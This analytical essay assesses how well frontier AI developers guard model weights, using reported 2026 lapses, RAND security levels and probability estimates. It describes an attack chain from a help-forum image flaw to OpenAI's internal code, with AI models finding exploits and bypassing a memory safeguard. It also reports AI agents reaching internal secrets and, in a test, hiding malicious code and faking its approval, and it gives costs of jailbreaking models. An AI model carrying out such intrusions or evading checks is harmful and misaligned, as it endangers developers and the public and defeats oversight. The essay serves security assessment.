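A larger company is also more likely to leak a key, even if its staff are equally careful. If each employee has a 0.1 percent chance per year of publishing a key, a company of 200 has an 18 percent chance of at least one leak in a year, and a company of 5,000 has a 99 percent chance. Similarly, it is hard to judge Google by counting its flaws, because it has so many products that outsiders will keep finding flaws in some of them. For example, the security company Tenable found nine flaws in Looker Studio, a Google tool for making charts and reports from business data. A flaw in a reporting tool is almost no evidence of how well Google DeepMind's weights are guarded.

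Size only partly explains the leaks. One company in Wiz's sample had leaked a secret despite having no public code folders and only 14 members on GitHub, while another had 60 folders, 28 members and no leak. Wiz reasonably concludes that companies can prevent these leaks.

### Anthropic's lapses in 2026

The second premise is weaker, because a developer can protect a few systems strictly while being careless with most of the others. RAND's higher security levels depend on this kind of separation. Anthropic is a useful test case because it has published an unusual amount about how it protects its weights and also had three public lapses in March and April 2026.

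According to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic left close to 3,000 files open to the public in March. They included a draft blog post about Mythos, a powerful model it hadn't announced. A wrong setting in Anthropic's content management system, the software it uses to publish web pages, exposed the files.

Days later, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, about 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* explains that someone included an internal debugging file in a routine update, and the file pointed to an archive of the full code on Anthropic's cloud storage. Within hours, people had copied the code across GitHub. It contained dozens of finished but unreleased features, so competitors could see what Anthropic planned to launch.

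Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, thought someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release checks. Anthropic told Nolan that nobody had bypassed them and that the cause was human error in packaging the release. Anthropic's version isn't much more reassuring, since it means the normal checks let half a million lines of private code through.

In April, members of a private Discord group began using Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, although Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account of the incident. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access. The group guessed the model's online location using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained by breaking into Mercor, an AI training startup. Anthropic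 later said that contractors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform, probably referring to the same incident.

None of the three lapses exposed model weights or tested the controls that protect them. Anthropic requires two people to approve access to its weights and limits how fast data can leave its systems. These rules don't apply to a draft blog post or a software update, and the Discord group could only send questions to Mythos.

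Even Anthropic's critics don't conclude that its weights are easy to steal. *Closing the AI Security Gap* criticises Anthropic's baseline, but it puts frontier developers at about SL3 overall and credits Anthropic with a measure that RAND requires only at SL4. If both assessments are right, a company can be careless about what it publishes and still guard its weights fairly well.

David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group had got into Mythos, China must have done so already. It is plausible that China has used the model, since thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access and a spy would need only one of their accounts. But this doesn't show that China could copy the weights, because a customer's account doesn't give access to them.

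The second premise still has some support. People also have to configure the controls on weights, and a team in a hurry can misconfigure an approval rule as easily as a website. Anthropic's August report also described gaps in its monitoring of some very sensitive machines, so its mistakes haven't all involved peripheral systems. The three public lapses are a reason to ask for independent tests of Anthropic's weight controls, but they don't show that those controls would fail.

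### OpenAI's forum and its internal code

In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. The public learned of it the following year from press reports, which Woollacott covered in *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*.

A security test in July 2026, described in the September post *Hacking OpenAI* (Jaiswal, Pedhapati and Maini, 2026), went further. Three researchers at the startup Hacktron began with OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on software from the company Discourse. When a user uploads an image in the format that iPhones use, the forum passes it to a free program called libheif. The forum had an old version of libheif with a flaw that let a specially made image run an attacker's code.

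Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found the flaw, but a safeguard that scatters a program's data around the computer's memory stopped the first attack on OpenAI's forum. Claude Opus 5 came out during the test and quickly found a way past the safeguard, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*.

The researchers now controlled the forum, which people sign in to with their OpenAI accounts. A mistake in OpenAI's login system let them take over the ChatGPT accounts of employees who had signed in there. One employee had connected an account to OpenAI's private code on GitHub. The researchers used it to propose a harmless change to the company's main internal code collection, which proved they had access without their having to read anything secret. The whole project took less than 72 hours.

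Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, argues that any competent security programme should have routinely dealt with both flaws. This seems fair for the login mistake, which was OpenAI's own. The criticism is harsher for the forum flaw, because another company ran the forum and libheif's developers hadn't labelled their fix as a security fix. OpenAI had also excluded the forum from its bug bounty, which gave honest researchers less reason to examine it but wouldn't have deterred criminals.

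In the test, one login system connected a help forum to a developer's private code, though the two look like separate systems. This weakens the claim that lapses in a company's peripheral systems are no evidence of how well it protects its important ones.

It still doesn't show that the researchers could have reached the weights. OpenAI said in 2024 that more than one person had to approve access to the storage that holds its sensitive weights, so one employee's account shouldn't be enough. The researchers stopped after proving they could reach the code. A real attacker might have searched it for passwords, or tried to secretly add a change that would later run on machines with access to the weights.

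The test reveals much more about how well OpenAI guards its algorithmic insights than about how well it guards its weights. Deutscher reports that sources told the Wall Street Journal the code collection contained "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". Both of OpenAI's breaches involved private knowledge of its technology, probably because this knowledge is in the code and conversations that staff use every day. Lapses in everyday systems are therefore better evidence about insights than about weights.

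### What outsiders don't see

Outside scans cannot detect some of the worst security failures. In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents got into its internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including login details from its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

A company can secure its public systems and still miss a dishonest employee. In Google's best-documented failure, Linwei Ding copied confidential files from his work laptop for about a year, and a scan of Google's websites during that time would also have shown nothing unusual.

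A leaked key occasionally gives access to the models themselves. Wiz found a Hugging Face key in a deleted copy of one unnamed company's code that gave access to about 1,000 private models. Anyone with the key could probably have downloaded their weights. Other keys from the same company's staff exposed the training data for many private models. These leaks are direct evidence that the company was protecting its models badly.

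### Whether security ratings predict breaches

Other industries have tested a similar inference on thousands of organisations. Rating companies such as BitSight and SecurityScorecard score organisations on public signs of carelessness. Buyers and insurers use the scores to judge a company's security, according to *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (2026).

Signals like these do predict ordinary incidents. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, Liu, Sarabi and colleagues gave a computer model 258 measurements of each organisation's network, such as badly configured servers and spam sent from its addresses. They trained and tested the model on more than 1,000 incidents from 2013 and 2014. It flagged 90 percent of the organisations that had an incident and 10 percent of those that didn't.

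A model this accurate would still raise many false alarms. If 20 out of 1,000 organisations have an incident in a given year, it would flag 18 of them and 98 of the other 980, so only about 16 percent of the flagged organisations would have an incident.

The incidents also differ from the theft of model weights. Many were website defacements or attacks on web applications. Only 16 of the roughly 700 incidents from the study's largest source were cyber-espionage. Liu and colleagues also excluded deliberate misuse by insiders. Spies and insiders are the main worry for an AI developer that has already defended against ordinary criminals.

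A newer study, *Scoring the Unscorables* (Sarabi, Karir and Liu, 2025), predicted incidents from the software visible on an organisation's website, and its accuracy fell when the type of incident changed. It scored each model by how often the model ranked a random victim as riskier than a random non-victim, so guessing would score 50 percent. A model trained and tested on ransomware victims scored 86.7 percent. Another, trained on a broader mix of hacking incidents, scored 92.3 percent on similar incidents but 79.3 percent on the ransomware victims. Ransomware and other hacking are fairly similar crimes, so accuracy would probably fall further for a state's theft of model weights. Researchers can't easily check this because very few such thefts are public.

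Ratings can also differ a lot for the same organisation. Keskin, Caramancion and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Third-Party Risk Management*, asked four companies to rate the University at Albany. Converted to a common scale, the scores were 57, 60 to 63, 68 and 80 percent. Three companies called the university high-risk or placed it near the bottom of its sector, while the fourth gave it a B. This is only one university, but an outsider who bought a single rating could have come away with either impression. *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk* (2022) calls outside ratings an "approximate signal" and notes that public data misses much of a company's internal security.

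Incidents can also be a misleading measure of security resources. *STRisk* (2024) mentions earlier research in which organisations that invested more in IT security had a higher risk of a data breach. This is probably because attractive targets spend more on security and better-equipped security teams notice more of the attacks on them. A frontier developer that reports many incidents may therefore have better security than one that reports none.

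### What the response adds

How a developer responds to a lapse may reveal more about its security than the lapse does. An employee at almost any company could publish a key by mistake. To respond well, the company needs a working contact address, someone on duty with the authority to act, and a record of what each key opens. It would also need that person and that record during a theft of weights, since a limit on outgoing data only gives someone more time to act.

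The known responses vary widely:

| Lapse | Response |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's open database, 2025 | Closed within hours of the warning at most |
| xAI's first leaked key, 2025 | Still working almost two months after a warning to the employee, then revoked within about a day of a report to the company |
| OpenAI's forum and login flaws, 2026 | Fixed on OpenAI's side about 14 hours after the report |
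| Unauthorised use of Anthropic's Mythos, 2026 | Group still had access when Bloomberg reported it later that month |

OpenAI's fix was quick, especially for a Saturday. According to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026), the company also cancelled the affected login sessions and access tokens, so that anyone who had already got in would lose access. But the timeline from Jaiswal and colleagues shows that they entered the employee's account several hours after sending their first report. A hostile group would have had those same hours without alerting OpenAI.

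In the Mythos case, Anthropic's response is more troubling than the lapse itself. Anthropic had called the model too dangerous for general release, yet the group used it continuously, and Anthropic apparently didn't stop them before the press found out. Such misuse is hard to spot because someone with a contractor's access may look like an ordinary user. An insider who copies weights is hard to spot for the same reason.

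Many AI startups respond poorly to warnings about leaked secrets. Almost half of Wiz's warnings either didn't reach the company or got no reply. The companies may have fixed some of these leaks without replying, but Wiz found that many had no official channel for such reports.

A repeated lapse suggests that the company dealt with the first one without fixing its cause. Anthropic first exposed Claude Code's source in February 2025, 13 months before the larger leak. A second xAI key leaked ten weeks after the company revoked the first.

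Response times are hard to compare because some problems are easier to fix than others. DeepSeek only had to close a database to outsiders, while OpenAI had to repair a login system that its customers were using. Outsiders also mostly see how a company handles warnings from other people. They rarely learn how quickly it notices an intruder by itself, which matters more when someone is trying to steal weights secretly.

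### How far one lapse should move an estimate

Bayes' rule gives a way to put these points together. An outsider starts with the odds that a developer's weights are poorly protected. He then multiplies them by how much more likely the new evidence is at a poorly protected developer than at a well-protected one:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if protection is poor ÷ chance if it is good)

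Suppose he starts with a 40 percent chance that protection is poor, which is odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. He thinks that 80 percent of poorly protected developers and 50 percent of well-protected ones will have a minor public lapse within a few years. He also expects a slow response from 60 percent of the poorly protected developers and 20 percent of the well-protected ones. All these numbers are invented.

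| Evidence | Chance if protection is poor | Chance if protection is good | New estimate that protection is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor lapse, response unknown | 80% | 50% | 52% |
| Minor lapse, slow response | 48% | 10% | 76% |
| Minor lapse, fast response | 32% | 40% | 35% |
| Leaked key that opens private models | 10% | 1% | 87% |

The lapse alone raises the estimate from 40 to 52 percent, because its likelihood ratio is just 1.6 (80 divided by 50). A slow response then raises it to 76 percent, while a fast one lowers it to 35 percent. The leaked key to private models has the largest effect, because a well-protected developer would very rarely leak one.

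Three independent minor lapses would raise the estimate to 73 percent. Anthropic's three lapses in 2026 may not have been independent, because two happened within days of each other and a hurried period before a launch could have caused both. If so, those two should count as little more than one.

A clean record can also mislead, because researchers may not have looked closely for lapses. If they had examined a developer thoroughly and found none, the estimate would fall from 40 to 21 percent. If there was only a one in five chance that anyone had done so, the estimate would fall only to 38 percent. Moonshot and MiniMax may be closer to the second case, so having no known lapses should hardly change the estimate for either company.

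## How far apart are the best- and worst-protected developers?

The best-protected frontier developers are probably one or two levels above the worst on RAND's scale. The leaders seem to be at SL3 or slightly below, which should stop most criminal groups, while the weakest may stop little more than amateurs. OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be the only two of the thirteen developers with publicly reported levels, so most of the rest is inference. The best-protected developers have far more security staff than the worst, and a thief would have to spend somewhere between ten and a thousand times as much to steal from them. The gap nearly disappears if the thief works for one of the most capable states.

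### The published ratings

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal, two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council at the White House and has examined how both companies protect themselves, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and well short of what it takes to stop a state like China. Anthropic replied that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. Reuters said it could not verify the story.

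Later accounts made the rating slightly less clear. The text of Mehta (2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts the companies "at or below" level 3, but its summary has only "below". The difference matters because a developer at level 3 should stop crime syndicates and dishonest employees, and one below it may not. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) notes that the rating describes the companies, not their models. RAND wrote its levels for systems, and a company can guard one model much more tightly than another, so a single level for a whole company is a simplification.

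The only public estimate that separates the leaders from the stragglers dates from 30 May 2025, when Thiergart told a conference that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced might have begun on SL4, while others were "at a much lower security point". Her task force has about 40 members from across the industry, so she had better contacts than most outsiders, but she named no developers and stressed that this was her own estimate. She also said that some researchers still kept weights on their laptops, which RAND rules out at SL2 and above.

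These are the public estimates, with what each was based on:

| Date | Who | Estimate | Access to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, on itself | Protects weights against attackers other than states | Full, but it was judging its own work |
| 30 May 2025 | Thiergart | Most developers between SL2 and SL3, a few perhaps starting SL4, some much lower | Contacts at the companies |
| 2026 | *Closing the AI Security Gap* | Frontier developers at about SL3 overall | Apparently public documents |
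| August 2026 | Anthropic, on itself and its rivals | No frontier developer can stop sophisticated insiders or states with new zero-days | Full for itself, none known for rivals |
| December 2026 | Reviews reported by the Financial Times | OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 | None inside Anthropic, according to Anthropic |
| December 2026 | Rosen | Neither company fully at SL3 | Her own study of both, extent unknown |

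Most of these estimates are close to SL3, but the six are not independent. The outsiders probably relied on many of the same documents, a large share of them written by Anthropic, so the agreement is more like that of two or three independent opinions.

Anthropic's objection about access is reasonable, since an outside reviewer can miss controls that the company keeps secret. But Anthropic's own August report leads to much the same rating, not fully at SL3, because it still leaves out many of the insiders that SL3 is supposed to stop. OpenAI has published less, so its rating depends more on reviewers whose evidence nobody else has seen.

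Giving reviewers access to a system can also lower its rating. In February and March 2026, a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The tester found several new weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic had fixed by August, according to ai.rud.is. The system doesn't directly guard the model weights, but a reviewer who had only read about it would probably have rated it too highly.

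### What the companies claim and recommend

When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it said they were meant to keep weights from non-state attackers and that the first version would "almost certainly not be perfect". It has since recommended stronger security than it claims to have. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the company's safety policy, Anthropic wants the whole industry to protect weights against insiders, including the chief executive, and names RAND's SL4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, puts its recommendations for the industry in a separate section from the company's own roadmap. SL4 is about one level above the one reviewers give Anthropic.

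Google DeepMind's framework is also limited as evidence, because its levels, from 2+ to 4, are recommendations for models with particular abilities, and the company hasn't said which level it has reached. No Chinese developer seems to have publicly claimed to meet a RAND level. Chinese companies have little reason to use an American think tank's scale, so the lack of claims probably has more to do with the scale's origin than with the quality of their security.

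### Why the AI Safety Index can't fill the gap

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index grades AI developers, but none of its 37 indicators measures how well a company protects its model weights. The closest is "Risk Treatment", which assesses the measures in a company's published safety framework, including those for containment. A company could do well on it with a good plan that it hadn't yet carried out. Overall, the index gives Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral an F.

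The overall grade is an average of six domains, most of which have little to do with theft. One covers information sharing, including whether a company publishes its system prompts and whether it answered the institute's survey. The latest survey was the first that xAI didn't answer. Another indicator is whether a developer stops people from removing a model's safeguards through further training. A developer that publishes its weights can hardly do that, however well it guards its unreleased models.

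The grades also don't match the few security estimates that exist. Anthropic scores 2.66 out of a possible 4.3 and OpenAI 2.28, yet the reported reviews put them at the same level. Google DeepMind scores only 2.01, although Thiergart said that most people regard Google as a leader in security. A company with careless management may well have careless security too, but an F is only weak evidence that its weights are poorly protected. The institute itself says that it can't easily tell poor disclosure from poor practice.

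### An estimate for each developer

The ranges below are judgements based on public evidence, not measured ratings. They apply to unreleased model weights. SL2.5 means the developer probably meets SL2 and a good part of SL3. "Moderate" confidence means roughly a 70 percent chance that the true level is within the range, "low" means about 50 percent, and "very low" means little better than a guess.

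| Developer | Range | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | SL2.5 to SL3.5 | Google's own hardware, detailed logs and restricted access, but an insider copied files for a year | Low |
| Anthropic | SL2.5 to SL3 | Ten published controls and the reported reviews, but insiders out of scope | Moderate |
| OpenAI | SL2 to SL3 | The reported reviews and approval rules, but testers reached its internal code | Moderate |
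| Meta | SL2 to SL3 | A large parent company and a closed building for its leading lab | Low |
| Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Huawei | SL1.5 to SL3 | Large security departments and their own clouds, but an intern sabotaged training at ByteDance | Low |
| xAI | SL1 to SL2.5 | Repeated failures of cheap controls, nothing public about its weights | Low |
| DeepSeek | SL1 to SL2.5 | A small staff and an open database, which it closed quickly | Low |
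| Z.ai, Moonshot AI, MiniMax | SL1 to SL2.5 | Little beyond their size and funding | Very low |

Google DeepMind has the highest upper limit because Google could build some SL4 measures into hardware it designs itself. No public evidence shows that it has done so for its AI weights. Ding's thefts keep the lower limit below SL3, though he took documents, not weights.

No public source describes how Tencent, Huawei, Moonshot or MiniMax protects an unreleased model. Their ranges are based on what companies of their size could plausibly manage, and a well-informed employee could probably improve on them easily.

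The ranges overlap, so the evidence doesn't rule out that Anthropic and DeepSeek are equally well protected, both at SL2.5. At the other extreme, Google DeepMind could be at SL3.5 and one of the startups at SL1, a gap of two and a half levels.

The worst-protected developer is likely to have a lower security level than the best guess for any one developer. Five developers in the table could be as low as SL1. If each had a one in four chance of being there, and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one was at SL1 would be 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76 percent. The real figure is probably lower, because the startups hire from the same pool of engineers and rent from some of the same clouds, so the chances aren't fully independent. The gap between a leader and a typical startup may be about one level, but the gap between the best- and worst-protected developers is more likely to be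 two.

### The gap in staff and time

The gap looks largest when measured by headcount. ByteDance has more than 100,000 employees, and DeepSeek had fewer than 200 in 2025, a ratio of over 500 to one. If both put 5 percent of their staff on security, ByteDance would have at least 5,000 security staff and DeepSeek no more than ten. But most of ByteDance's 5,000 would be protecting TikTok, Douyin and other products. If a twentieth of their work covered AI training, that would equal the work of 250 people, and the ratio would fall to 25 to one.

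Even a ratio of 25 to one overstates the difference in protection. ByteDance's range in the table is only half a level above DeepSeek's, because extra staff add less once the basics are in place. A company's first security engineer can secure exposed databases and revoke old keys, while the two-hundredth may be working on a flaw that no attacker will ever use.

The gap can also be measured in time. Thiergart put most developers between SL2 and SL3 in May 2025, and the reviews reported in December 2026 put two of the leaders at or just below SL3. If both are right, the leaders gained less than one level in about 18 months. At that pace, a developer two levels behind would need at least three years to reach the leaders' current level.

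It could probably do so faster, because the lower levels are cheaper and the methods are well known. The leaders' next steps are harder. Rosen told the Financial Times that they would have to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control over suppliers and restrict what employees can access. Mehta notes that these measures could slow the development of new models. She also wants the US government to share classified threat assessments with the companies. If the leaders delay these steps while the others catch up on the basics, the gap will narrow.

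### The gap in the attacker's budget

RAND's security levels are ordered but unevenly spaced. Its figures for operational capacity show how much more an attacker needs at each level. A developer's level can be matched either to the strongest class of attacker the developer should be able to stop, or to the next class up, which is the first that might get through.

| Developer's level | Budget of the strongest attacker it should stop | Budget of the next class up |
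|---|---|---|
| SL1 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| SL2 | $10,000 | $1 million |
| SL3 | $1 million | $10 million |

Stealing from a developer at SL3 therefore costs 10 or 100 times as much as stealing from one at SL2, depending on the reading, and 1,000 times as much as stealing from one at SL1 on either reading. The difference in labour is similar. An OC4 operation takes 100 people working for a year, while an OC2 operation takes one person several weeks. If "several" means four, the OC4 operation takes about 1,300 times as much labour.

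These figures are upper limits for each class of attacker, so they show the scale of the difference, not the price of a particular theft. They also don't apply to insiders, who already have access. At a company that can't stop its own staff, a theft might cost no more than a bribe to one engineer, and Ding spent almost nothing to copy the files at Google.

The figures are also from 2024, and AI has made many attacks cheaper since then. The Future of Life Institute cites research in which Anthropic's Mythos wrote working attacks on previously unknown software flaws, sometimes for $50 a run or less. According to Anthropic, one person can now mount hacking campaigns that used to need a state's resources (Riley 2026, *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped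 between December 2025 and August 2026, which it calls its most notable cases, not typical ones. In all but one of them, a distillation case, the operators used models weaker than Fable or Mythos.

AI can also take over attack work that requires patience. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times on several models, with internet access and no safeguards. In ten runs, the models acted against real targets. ai.rud.is describes the most serious attempt, in which an agent offered an open-source project a genuine bug fix with malicious code hidden inside it, then used a second account to fake approval for the change. A human team might spend weeks on an attack like that.

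AI probably doesn't cut every attacker's costs by the same factor, so it probably changes the ratios in the table. New zero-days are one of the main things that separate the states in OC4 from the criminals in OC3, and cheaper zero-days would weaken a developer at SL3 more than one at SL1, which was already easy to break into. But AI can't easily bribe a guard or walk into a data centre, which attackers have to do more of when a developer is well protected. The effect of cheaper zero-days looks stronger at the moment, so the gap in attackers' budgets is probably somewhat smaller than in RAND's figures. However, defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, and the leading developers get those models first.

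### The gap against the most capable states

No published rating puts a developer firmly at SL4, the lowest level that should stop an ordinary operation by a leading state. RAND estimates that such a state can run more than 100 of these operations a year. Attacking all thirteen developers once would use less than 13 percent of that capacity, so the state wouldn't have to look for the easiest target.

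Government agencies with far more experience of espionage also struggle to keep these attackers out. US officials suspect hackers linked to China of breaking into several agencies and reaching sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). The hackers used an AI tool called Artex, which can attack many organisations at once. The case makes it hard to believe that a company at SL3 could keep such hackers out. It doesn't prove that stronger defences would also fail, because the networks the hackers reached may not have been the agencies' best-protected ones.

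Suppose, using invented numbers, that one state operation has a 60 percent chance of success against a developer at SL3 and a 95 percent chance against one at SL1. After three independent attempts, the chances of at least one success would be 94 percent and almost 100 percent. A thousandfold difference in cost would then correspond to a difference of about 6 percentage points in the chance of success.

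The better-protected developer may still gain some time. An OC4 operation can last a year, and by one estimate open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. If strong defences delay a theft by six months, an equally good open model may be free to download by then. The benefit of the delay disappears if the thieves keep their access and take the next model as soon as it is finished.

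### Which way the estimate is likely to be wrong

Estimates of the gap are more likely to be too large than too small, perhaps by 60 to 40. Outsiders can most easily see a company's size and its public lapses, and both make the gap look larger than it is. Google's thousands of security staff mostly protect things other than AI, and xAI's leaked keys didn't expose any weights.

The leaders' ratings may also be too generous, because reviewers can give a company credit for a control it has described without testing whether it works. Each RAND level requires every measure on its list. Rating a developer 2.9 for having nine tenths of the SL3 measures would be misleading if the missing tenth included the rule that stops an engineer from copying the weights, since a dishonest engineer could then steal them as easily as at SL2. The Chinese developers' ratings may be too low, because they publish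 very little about their controls and reviewers can mistake that silence for weakness. The low limits in the table probably reflect this to some extent.

An estimate of two levels could also understate the gap, mainly because outsiders have barely examined some of the startups. One of them could be below SL1, with its newest weights on a server that anyone can reach. The gap would then be wider than two levels, and an ordinary criminal could steal from that startup for almost no money. This is a serious possibility for ordinary criminals, but a leading state would find even that startup only slightly easier to steal from than the other developers.

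## Why would the least protected developer matter to everyone else?

If several developers hold equally dangerous models, a thief needs only one and can take it from the developer with the weakest security. Everyone else then faces the consequences, including companies that spent heavily on their own security. But the least protected developer matters this much only if it has something a thief can't get more easily elsewhere. Chinese startups that soon publish their best models often have nothing like that. xAI and the large Chinese groups that keep their best models closed are better candidates for a poorly protected developer with a model worth stealing.

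### The weakest-link argument

Safety from stolen AI models is a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they helped to pay for it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the supply of a public good isn't always the sum of what people contribute. It can instead equal the smallest contribution (the weakest-link rule) or the largest (the best-shot rule).

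In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applies the idea to computer security. He compares the weakest-link case to a city wall that is only as good as its lowest point. Nobody gains by building their stretch higher than the lowest one, so the party with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for everyone.

Suppose two developers' safety depends on the smaller of their two efforts, x, and the chance of failure is e^(−x). Avoiding failure is worth 20 times the cost of a unit of effort to the first developer, but only twice that cost to the second. Each stops when another unit would cost more than it gains. The first would like to continue until the chance of failure is 1 in 20, but the second stops at 1 in 2. Because only the smaller effort counts, the first stops there too. The level of effort that is best for the two combined would reduce the chance to 1 in 11.

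Hirshleifer found that people underprovide a public good much less under the weakest-link rule than when contributions add up, because anyone who contributes too little also harms himself. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. Varian shows that identical parties would even choose the ideal level. But AI developers are far from identical, and he also shows that when costs differ, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more parties join.

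The pure weakest-link theory leaves out that a developer loses money and its lead if someone steals its own model, whatever happens to its rivals. That is why Anthropic hasn't cut its security to the level of the worst-protected company. The least protected developer can still determine much of the risk to everyone outside these companies, even though it doesn't determine how well the others protect themselves.

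### A calculation with five developers

If thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least one model is:

P = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the chance of a theft from developer i in a year, and Π multiplies the terms for all the developers. If five developers had yearly risks of 2, 5, 5, 15 and 30 percent (invented figures), the chance of no theft from any of them would be 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.70, or about 53 percent. The chance of at least one theft would therefore be about 47 percent.

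| Change | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| Best developer's risk falls from 2% to 1% | 47% |
| Worst developer's risk falls from 30% to 15% | 36% |
| Worst developer's risk falls to zero | 25% |

Halving the worst-protected developer's risk of theft lowers the total risk by 11 percentage points, compared with about half a point for the best-protected developer. The other developers still matter, because even if nothing could be stolen from the worst-protected one, there would be a one in four chance of a theft from one of the other four.

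Thefts aren't independent, because developers face some of the same attackers and use some of the same software. At one extreme, any attacker able to steal from a well-protected developer could also steal from every less protected one. The total risk would then be 30 percent, the risk of the least protected developer alone. Halving that developer's risk would halve the total, while improving the best-protected developer's security would not change it. At the other extreme, no two thefts happen in the same year, and the total is the sum of the individual risks, 57 percent.

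Thieves may also respond to better security at one developer by putting more effort into stealing from another, so improving security at the least protected developer could help less than the formula suggests. This has happened with distillation, which trains one model on another's answers. According to Anthropic, Z.ai's researchers gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they judged their safeguards to be weaker.

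Improving one developer's security barely reduces the chance that a leading state steals a model from at least one of them. Suppose such a state has a 60 percent chance of stealing a model from each of the three best-protected developers, 80 percent for the fourth and 95 percent for the least protected. It would have a 99.9 percent chance of getting at least one model. Halving the least protected developer's risk would reduce that to 99.3 percent. The case for helping that developer first therefore rests mainly on the threat from criminals and less capable states.

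### Are the models interchangeable?

The five models are rarely equally dangerous, although the formula treats them as if they were. The research organisation Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

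The gap may have narrowed, since Kimi K3.1 Pro came close to the best closed models on a general index in October, but it could still be wide for the most dangerous abilities. K3.1 Pro's predecessor, Kimi K3, did significantly worse at hacking tasks than the latest frontier models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, compared with Epoch AI's average of four months for general ability.

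The best-guarded developer may also have the models most worth stealing. If only one company has a model with some dangerous ability, the security of other developers doesn't affect whether that ability is stolen. Their security begins to matter as they catch up, but only until anyone can download a model with the same ability.

Suppose the developer with the 2 percent risk reaches a dangerous ability first. The two with 5 percent risks reach it two months later, the one with 15 percent after three months and the worst-protected one after six. If each developer's risk is spread evenly over the year, the chance of a theft before an equally able open model appears is:

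| Open model appears after | Chance of a theft before then | With the worst developer's risk halved |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 8 months | 17% | 15% |
| 12 months | 33% | 27% |

The worst-protected developer's security matters a lot if abilities are published 12 months after they first appear, because it then has each ability for six months before anyone publishes it. If the lag is only four months, the ability is already public by the time that developer catches up, so it has nothing worth stealing. The weakest-link argument is therefore strongest for a developer that is close to the frontier, is poorly protected and keeps its models closed. xAI seems to fit best, and Alibaba may fit now that it has kept Qwen4-Max closed. DeepSeek and Moonshot fit only in the weeks or months before they release each model.

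Some models with dangerous abilities are already free to download. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping to write attacks on software. Epoch AI reports that in another test, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that users hadn't yet received into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A criminal gang that can download these models has little reason to break into a data centre.

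Other attackers can get help from a closed model by bypassing its safeguards. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a reliable way to do this for four leading models. The estimate was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5, or $24 for hacking alone, and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). FAR.AI found no such method for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

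Google is probably among the best at guarding weights, yet its model was one of the two easiest to misuse. The company whose models are easiest to misuse may therefore be different from the one whose models are easiest to steal. Someone who wants help with a single attack would do much better to spend $58 than to steal a model. Theft mainly suits those who want to run a model secretly and on a large scale, or to build on it, which probably means states and rival developers.

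### Distillation as an alternative to theft

Rival developers can get part of a model's ability without stealing the weights. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, the company accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets |
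|---|---|---|
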